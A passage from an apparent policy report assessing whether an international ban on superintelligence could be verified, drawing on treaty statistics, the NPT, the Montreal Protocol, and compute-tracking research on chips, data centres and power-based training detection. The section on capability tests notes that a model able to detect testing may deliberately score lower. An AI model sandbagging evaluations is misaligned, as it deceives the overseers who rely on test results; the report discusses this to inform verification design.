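*Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (Javorsky, 2023) argues that biology is the better model for governing AI. Javorsky, who worked at the Future of Life Institute, credits the Biological Weapons Convention with stopping an arms race in uncontrollable weapons, and credits safety rules with letting medicine advance without a public backlash. She thinks nuclear power suffered because people learned about the bomb first.

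Rules and innovation can coexist. Drug companies test products for years before selling them, and they still produced COVID-19 vaccines quickly. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from greatly expanding its germ-weapons programme after signing it. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is a better example of restraint. President Nixon could give up these weapons because he had nuclear weapons and his advisers thought germs had little military value.

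A trained AI model resembles a germ in that it is easy to copy, hard to recall and useful to civilians, and it might harm whoever releases it. The facilities that make the most capable models are more like nuclear plants, because they are very large, use a lot of power and depend on rare chips. The motives also resemble those of 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union each expected nuclear technology to decide who would dominate.

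Controls on chips are more likely to work than controls on germs as long as dangerous models need large data centres. If more efficient methods allow someone to train such a model on a few ordinary machines, inspectors will face much the same difficulty as in biology, where a small laboratory can look innocent and a state can hide a large programme for almost twenty years.

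## Statistical and comparative studies of treaties and technological restraint

Individual cases can support almost any view of treaties. A supporter can cite the ban on blinding lasers, and a critic can cite the Soviet germ-weapons programme. Some researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many treaties or countries.

### Which treaties work

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the broadest attempt. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine. Those covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

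The studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty seems to raise trade by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, Z is 2.

On average, trade and finance treaties achieved their aims. Treaties in the other five fields had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

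The team also compared four features that negotiators can choose, which were complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature linked to better results. This contradicts Abram and Antonia Chayes, who called the effort to put sanctions in treaties "largely a waste of time", as quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006). The team had announced the comparison in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not just search the data for a pattern after the fact.

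The finding has a much narrower basis than it appears to. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* gives the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms in each field.

| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable |

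Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement depends on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 others, and those two could have succeeded for other reasons. None of the security treaties had an enforcement mechanism, so the study cannot show how one would affect an arms control agreement, let alone a ban on large training runs.

Another difficulty is that Z-statistics depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as many independent observations, the standard error halves and Z doubles, even if the treaty's effect is the same. Trade economists have figures for most pairs of countries in most years, whereas researchers on nuclear proliferation have a few dozen weapons programmes to study. Some of the apparent advantage of trade treaties may come from this difference. A security treaty could also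 have a real effect that is too hard to measure, because researchers can't observe the wars or weapons it prevented.

The results for oversight and transparency are a poor guide to what happens when American inspectors count Russian missiles, because oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads reports written by the governments themselves. The results may therefore be less discouraging than they look for the draft AI treaties, which rely on inspectors.

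Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, which favours MIRI's plan to start with the United States and China, though small groups may succeed because their members already agree. Researchers also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. Governments may instead sign after changing course, as the United States did with the Biological Weapons Convention, three years after it renounced germ weapons.

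### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop states from seeking the bomb?

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could be less likely than non-members to build nuclear weapons even if the treaty changed no country's behaviour, because countries may join or stay out according to what they already want. For example, 90 of 100 countries might have no interest in nuclear weapons and join, while the other ten want the option of a bomb and stay out. If five of those ten built one, half the non-members would have a bomb and no member would.

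Political scientists call this sorting "screening", as opposed to "constraining". In an earlier debate about the rules of the International Monetary Fund, Jana von Stein found that screening explained much of the rules' apparent effect. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and disputed her statistical method.

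Of 13 early statistical studies of the NPT, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for screening, the tendency of treaties to attract countries that would have complied anyway. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances and an estimate of its preferences. They then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons.

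The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14 per cent for comparable members. If these estimates are right, the treaty prevented more than four-fifths of the pursuit that would otherwise have occurred among those members.

Matching works only if the researchers have measured whatever affects both joining the treaty and wanting a bomb. The most important variable, whether a government secretly wants a bomb, is also the one it is most likely to hide. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS regards theirs as the most credible statistical estimate so far, but warns that the available data may never be able to isolate the treaty's effect. There have been few nuclear weapons programmes, and historians disagree about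 when some of them began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the results of such studies.

Nicholas Miller argues in his book *Stopping the Bomb* that US sanctions, and the threat of them, did much to limit proliferation from the 1970s. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Andrew Coe, who co-wrote the model of inspections described earlier, found the case for sanctions convincing. If Washington was harder on suspicious treaty members than on countries that had never joined, some of the restraint that statistical studies attribute to the treaty could have resulted from American pressure. The treaty and American pressure also reinforced each other in a way that a study looking for enforcement only in treaty texts would miss, because a broken promise gave Washington a reason to act and inspectors could supply the evidence.

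Jeffrey Kaplow argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) that NPT members watch one another and are more likely to cheat when violations are common. He supports this with statistical tests and the history of Japan's deliberations about nuclear weapons. It follows that a country outside the NPT may feel safer, and want a bomb less, because its neighbours have joined. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison would then understate what the treaty achieved. Kaplow's argument also suggests that breaches in the first few years of an AI treaty would be especially damaging, because the treaty would have no record of compliance.

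The hardest part of the AI problem is getting a leading power to give up something it regards as decisive. Even if the estimate is accurate, it can't be used to judge whether a treaty would achieve this, because the NPT let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons. But if the United States and China agreed to a ban and pressed everyone else to join, the nuclear record gives some reason to expect that most countries would comply.

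### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The original agreement would have cut CFC production by about half. Governments later tightened it to an almost complete ban, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

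A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have gone on making cheap CFCs while everyone else paid to protect the ozone layer. The drafters discouraged this with trade restrictions. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

A simple model shows why these restrictions became stronger as more countries joined. Suppose that replacing CFCs costs a country c, that losing all its trade in the affected goods would cost it L, and that a share m of that trade is with members. Ignoring any benefit to the ozone layer, the country gains by joining if:

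m × L > c

If c is 3 and L is 10, a country joins once members account for more than 30 per cent of its trade. Each new member raises that share for the countries still outside, so a moderately large group can lead the rest to join.

Payments lower the cost, c. In 1990 governments set up a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, and it has since provided more than $4 billion. If the fund pays two-thirds of the cost in the example, the country joins when only 10 per cent of its trade is with members. China and India waited to join until governments had agreed on the fund. South Korea, a major exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, largely because of the trade restrictions.

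Under MIRI's agreement, members would similarly refuse to sell AI chips and many other processors to outsiders. For a medium-sized country that imports all its advanced chips, L would be very large. But c must now include whatever the country expects to gain from building superintelligence. If its leaders value that gain at 50 and L is still 10, they will stay out even if every other country joins. CFCs offered no comparable gain, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for them. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* notes that some researchers consider ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members largely wanted the same thing.

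### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production for several years. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but leaks alone could not easily explain the increase. The most likely cause was new, unreported production.

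In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and acted against illegal producers. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average.

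Nobody had to use trade sanctions against China. The cheats seem to have been companies that were also breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to protect them once foreign scientists published the evidence. A government secretly building superintelligence for itself would be much less cooperative.

CFC-11 emissions were exceptionally easy to monitor. Winds carry the gas around the world, so scientists in Hawaii can detect a rise without permission to visit the factory, and other laboratories can check their figures. AI has no equivalent, since neither satellites nor air samples can distinguish a training run from other computing. If a company releases an unexpectedly capable model, others may infer that it broke the limit, but only after the model exists, and a company that cheats need not release anything.

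A worldwide inventory of AI chips would probably be the closest substitute. Authorities could compare the number of chips factories have made with the number owners have registered or destroyed, much as Montzka's team compared reported production with atmospheric measurements. But the inventory would have to be extremely accurate. If the world had 10 million H100s, an error of 1 per cent would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough to exceed MIRI's training ceiling within hours. Even a perfect inventory would not detect a forbidden training run on registered chips.

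The speed of the response also matters. About six years passed between the rise in CFC-11 emissions and their fall. That delay was tolerable because the extra gas damaged the ozone layer only gradually, and the layer takes decades to recover anyway. The same delay would be far too long for a treaty on training runs that last a few months.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, disputed a claim often made by opponents of a ban on superintelligence, that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas also disputed it in *Paths Untaken* (2022). Both drew on examples of technologies that people had abandoned, delayed or never tried. Such examples are easy to overlook because a machine that nobody built cannot be preserved or displayed.

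AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

- geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to limit warming, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century;
- nuclear power in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year;
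- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Opponents in each case had a particular step to block, such as an outdoor experiment, a power station or an ethics committee's approval. The benefits would have been spread across the public, so few people had a strong personal reason to fight for them. An ethics committee is likely to be blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial, but not if thousands of strangers die because a vaccine came late. Opponents of AI could similarly try to block large data centres, which already face local campaigns. But the benefits of AI go to companies with a great deal of money to spend on lobbying.

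None of the three cases involved a state that expected to dominate its rivals. The restraint was also incomplete. France and China kept building reactors while Germany closed its own, and in 2021 British researchers deliberately exposed 36 volunteers to the coronavirus, too late to speed up the first vaccines. Slowing a technology in some places may be enough when the danger is local, but it would not prevent extinction if one successful project anywhere could cause it.

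The way AI Impacts chose its cases limits what anyone can conclude from them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes how the researchers looked for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, then picked a promising example to study. Because they searched for restraint, the cases they found were bound to show it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also includes cases in which people only showed hesitation or caution, which would be true of many technologies that went ahead.

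The catalogue has 14 entries in its main category, three investigated and 11 merely plausible. Even if all 14 are real examples of restraint, nobody knows how many equally tempting and dangerous technologies there have been. If there were 20, restraint is common, but if there were 1,000, it is rare. The catalogue can therefore refute the claim that people always build what they have an incentive to build, but it can't show how likely they are to refrain from building superintelligence.

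The plausible entries are also varied. Countries used CFCs for decades before replacing them, and airships declined because of competition from aeroplanes as well as fears about safety. The cases closest to superintelligence are the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that some countries gave up, but AI Impacts lists them with land mines in a single entry and had not investigated them.

A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the weapons that military planners in 1960 expected to have by 2000. Researchers could then count how many governments built each weapon, and ask whether the others refrained because they feared the consequences or because the weapon was expensive or did not work.

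## Technical tests: can the limits be measured and compliance checked?

A limit on training runs works only if it keeps roughly the same meaning from year to year and inspectors can tell when someone exceeds it. Researchers have started to measure both, and much of the best evidence on inspection dates from the second half of 2026.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today would then no longer exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24.

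| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 10^25 operations become 10^24 | What 10^24 operations would achieve after three years, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.2 × 10^29 |

MIRI's draft uses the threefold rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked instead for individual models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less computation. The computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because there are so few data points. The rates of 16 and 60 in the table fall within that range, so nobody can rule them out, but the evidence for them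 is weak.

The rate of algorithmic progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. One estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. But when *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the main innovations on very small models, together they reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about eight. Most of the gain at large scale came from one change, the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Because progress of that kind comes in jumps, a ceiling might hold for years and then become obsolete after one discovery.

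A treaty body could lower the ceiling every year, but it would have to guess how fast. If it assumed a threefold yearly gain and the true gain was tenfold, the ceiling would be about 11 times too high after two years.

Growth in the number of chips causes a separate problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and finds that, as computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In Gan's simulations, safety research that both countries do and can verify keeps the agreement going until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it going until month 31.8. These figures are far too precise for an untried agreement, but the direction is plausible and supports MIRI's proposal to limit chip production.

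### Computation that a training limit misses

A model can also do better if its owner uses more computation to run it, for example by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. A limit on training does not count this computation. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens, and a thousand attempts of that length use about 2 × 10^18.

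Some drafts therefore limit speed too. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, *A Narrow Path* would forbid more than 10^19 operations per second. That is about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. A data centre operating at 40 per cent of that peak could in principle still run 200,000 copies of the model at 100 tokens per second each. If the model were good at AI research, those copies could do the work of a very large research staff.

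Developers could get around a limit on the size of a single cluster by spreading training over many sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each have 1,600 chips between them, which would reach 10^24 operations in about 18 days if the distance between sites caused no delay. In practice the delay is large, because the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model. For a model with 20 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 40 gigabytes, which takes more than five minutes to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A training step inside a data centre takes about a second. Researchers are developing methods that need less communication, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists them among the trends that will make any threshold harder to maintain. MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so its limit would cover this kind of training, but inspectors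 would still have to find a hundred small sites instead of one large one.

### Testing capabilities instead

The British and American bills partly avoid these problems by restricting what a system can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. This approach requires measuring the forbidden abilities, but current tests measure narrower abilities than the bills describe.

- **Hacking:** Testers give a model a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets. Real networks have defenders and unknown faults.
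- **Persuasion:** Testers usually ask volunteers for their opinions before and after a conversation with the model. The British draft is about manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, which no ethical experiment could test directly.
- **Automated research:** Testers set well-defined problems that a computer can mark, such as making a training program run faster. The British draft asks whether a system shapes the aims and methods of research without human approval.

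Test scores are also noisy. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks before a training run and 35 afterwards. If the tasks are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a gain of 10 points could easily be luck. Testers would need about 180 tasks in each test for a 10-point gain to be twice its standard error. A defendant facing life imprisonment for a "material improvement" would argue that the gain was luck.

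A test also stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Some testers score a model's research and software skills by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If the longest task in the test takes a person ten hours and the model nearly always completes it, the testers learn only that the model's score is above ten hours, and it could be 20 or 200. A court could not use such a test to show that a later version had improved, although it could still conclude that both versions were very capable.

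A model that can detect when it is being tested may deliberately do worse. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill, although a high score on a test it has not seen before is still good evidence that it has one. Someone might also get better results from the same model later, with better tools or more running time. These problems matter most for the American bill, which would require a developer to show within 30 days that it had removed a dangerous capability, because tests are badly suited to proving that a capability is absent.

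Technical tests may be more useful for starting an investigation than for deciding a case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests testing declared models for unexplained gains, which might mean a company had been doing forbidden research. If a test result only started an investigation, a false alarm would lead to questions instead of a prison sentence.

### Counting chips

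Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a system in which authorities would track AI chips from the factory, the chips would log their activity, and inspectors would re-run parts of the declared training to check it. Later proposals developed these ideas, and Wasil and colleagues (2024), Scher and Thiergart (2025) and Harack and colleagues (2025) added many more methods. A determined operator can evade any one of these methods, so most proposals combine several in the hope of making evasion slow, expensive and risky.

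New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible.

Existing chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and the data centres Epoch AI had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. *How to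 Catch a GPU* expects that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If they were as fast as H100s and someone managed to run them together, they would pass 10^24 operations in about 40 minutes.

Epoch AI got most of this information from public documents, and governments could demand sales records that it never saw. But no worldwide chip registry exists, and one that began with new chips would be incomplete for years, until the old ones wore out.

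### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside a fairly small building is suspicious. This clue disappears as data centres get smaller.

| H100s at the site | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
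|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large towers or water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two rows | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stands out; fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 290 days |

The times are calculated for chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling in a month while looking like an ordinary commercial building.

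The software developer Joshua Clymer has built a prototype that searches satellite images for data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. This was one small test with public images, and intelligence agencies may do much better, but none of the sites was deliberately hidden. The paper concludes that if a state actively conceals its data centres, nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

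Inspectors could also use electricity records to search for data centres, which use a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have steady loads too, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them larger than most data centres. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a government running a secret project would not allow.

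*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that efforts to find hidden chips will fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor declared ones. The eight proposals it compares focus most on monitoring declared chips.

### Inspections and location checks

An inspector in a declared data centre can compare serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but costly and intrusive. But in 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, over an alleged scheme that included deceiving inspectors about servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest verifying the identity of a sample of chips cryptographically. Video inspections are cheaper but less reliable, particularly now that AI can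 generate convincing live video.

They also propose a method that nobody has yet used for export controls. An authority would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If the owner had moved 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere, a request for 45 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had moved 1 per cent, the authority would need to request about 230 for the same chance. The disruption should be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

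A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow. Researchers have built a basic prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a chip manufacturer.

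Nvidia now has a commercial version, Fleet Intelligence. Installing it was optional when Nvidia first described it in December 2025, and the company said it could only read data, not switch off a chip, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to provide location information for American government audits. The system then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how auditors will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

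In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill containing them, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*.

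Location checks are more useful for enforcing export controls than for enforcing a ban on training, because a chip's location does not reveal how it is used. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also records power use, chip activity and the traffic between chips. Those records could help show what chips are doing, if inspectors could trust software that the operator installs.

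### Detecting training from electricity use

Inspectors can avoid that problem of trust by using their own electricity meter. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle, whereas running a model for customers produces a more irregular pattern.

In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training in this way, but several experiments have since provided some. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and trained software to recognise the patterns. Rahman and Tajdari tried something similar with the chip's own readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads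 from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but his software learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to predict how a cheat might disguise training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

| | What they monitored | Result | When the operator tried to hide training |
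|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One real chip | 97% accuracy in telling training from other work | Detection fell to 48–88% in the hardest cases; a second test raised it to at least 98% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of real chip | 98% accuracy | Detection fell as low as 43% |
| Kimpson | One real chip, for 23.4 hours | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Caught all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds |
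| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated data centre | Caught at least 96% of training in five-minute samples, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

These are good results for such a new field, but false alarms would be frequent at scale. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. The simulated meter would also produce many false alarms if it judged short samples separately. A 1 per cent rate means about three per site per day, or between 1,000 and 3,800 a day across all data centres above 10 MW. Judging a whole day's data together would reduce this to about one a day worldwide.

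Kimpson's method can also fail without anyone noticing. It needs a reference recording of permitted work, and if that recording is faulty, the software may treat training as normal. In one test, a seemingly harmless mismatch in the reference data made the software miss all 188 periods of training while raising no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors could have caught that fault by giving the software data from known training and checking that it responded, but other faults in the reference would pass this check.

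In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, training an equally good model under the most effective disguise they found took 93 to 267 per cent more computation. That would be a serious deterrent, but if efficiency tripled every year, the gains would offset the extra computation in seven to fourteen months.

Nobody has yet tested any of this in a real data centre. The model in Kimpson's experiment had 168 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a leading model. Other computing work with a similar rhythm can also produce meter readings that resemble those from training. A more basic limitation is that the drafts allow some training, so detecting it with a meter does not by itself show whether a run is an approved medical project or a forbidden attempt at superintelligence.

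### Checking how much work the chips did

To apply a ceiling, inspectors need to know the total number of operations, which they could estimate roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10^24 operations at peak speed. If inspectors knew the chips' average speed only to within ten percentage points of peak, their estimate could be off by 2.6 × 10^23 operations, more than twice what MIRI's draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

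Counters on the chips would be more exact. The H100 already has some, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. A purpose-built meter would take up little space. In one design, 10,000 small security circuits would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. But nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such meters, then another four years before enough chips had them. If the number of operations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would by then take between 1.5 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^22.

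Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. He thinks inspectors would need to be able to detect tampering with the meters but not to prevent it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the check must establish that the declared program really produces the claimed results, and that it is infeasible to produce a convincing declaration without doing the work. Checking only a sample reduces the computation needed. If a developer divides its record of a run into 10,000 parts and 2 per cent of them are false, repeating 114 parts at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a false one, using about 1 per cent of the original computation. However, inspectors would need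 the developer's code and data, which are what companies and governments most want to protect. They would also have to allow for small rounding differences between computers doing the same calculation. Ansari places a related method, cryptographic proof of training, among the least developed.

Repeating the declared work cannot show that the chips did nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not depend on a processor both sides trust. Inspectors could compare the fingerprints with the declaration but would still have to work out whether the recorded activity was allowed.

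If none of these methods is ready, MIRI's draft calls for switching the chips off. This is simple and reliable, so a treaty would not have to wait for better technology. But it would be hugely expensive, because people would lose the AI services that run on those chips. Better monitoring would mainly make a treaty cheaper to keep, which could decide whether governments sign it.

### Relying on people

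Small research projects are almost impossible to find by their equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations had needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them. Until then, inspectors would depend mainly on people who knew about the work.

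Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including interviews, search warrants and resident auditors. Rewards for whistleblowers have the best record in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share for reports of illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Nobody has measured how many secret AI projects such rewards would reveal. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff.

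Large projects should be hard to keep secret because any employee could report them. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent. With 20 employees, it would be 18 per cent. But the Soviet Union hid the scale of its germ-weapons programme for more than a decade, even though many people worked on it. In a state that punishes informants and their families, the chance that any one person will speak out may be far below 1 per cent.

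Scher's informal guess is that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, even if inspectors missed some of it, because most researchers obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies mainly to human researchers. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project will need far fewer people, so fewer could report it.

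## The record of export controls on computers, encryption and AI chips

To deny rivals a military advantage, the United States has restricted exports of fast computers, encryption software and, more recently, AI chips. It has left its own companies free to develop all three, so these controls are much weaker than a ban on superintelligence would be. But officials have faced some of the difficulties that a ban would also raise, because they have had to keep the thresholds for controlled goods up to date and find out where the goods had gone.

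### Supercomputers and a rising threshold

American rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export computers above a set limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) traces how that limit rose for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Military buyers faced a lower limit from 1996 to 2000.

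| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
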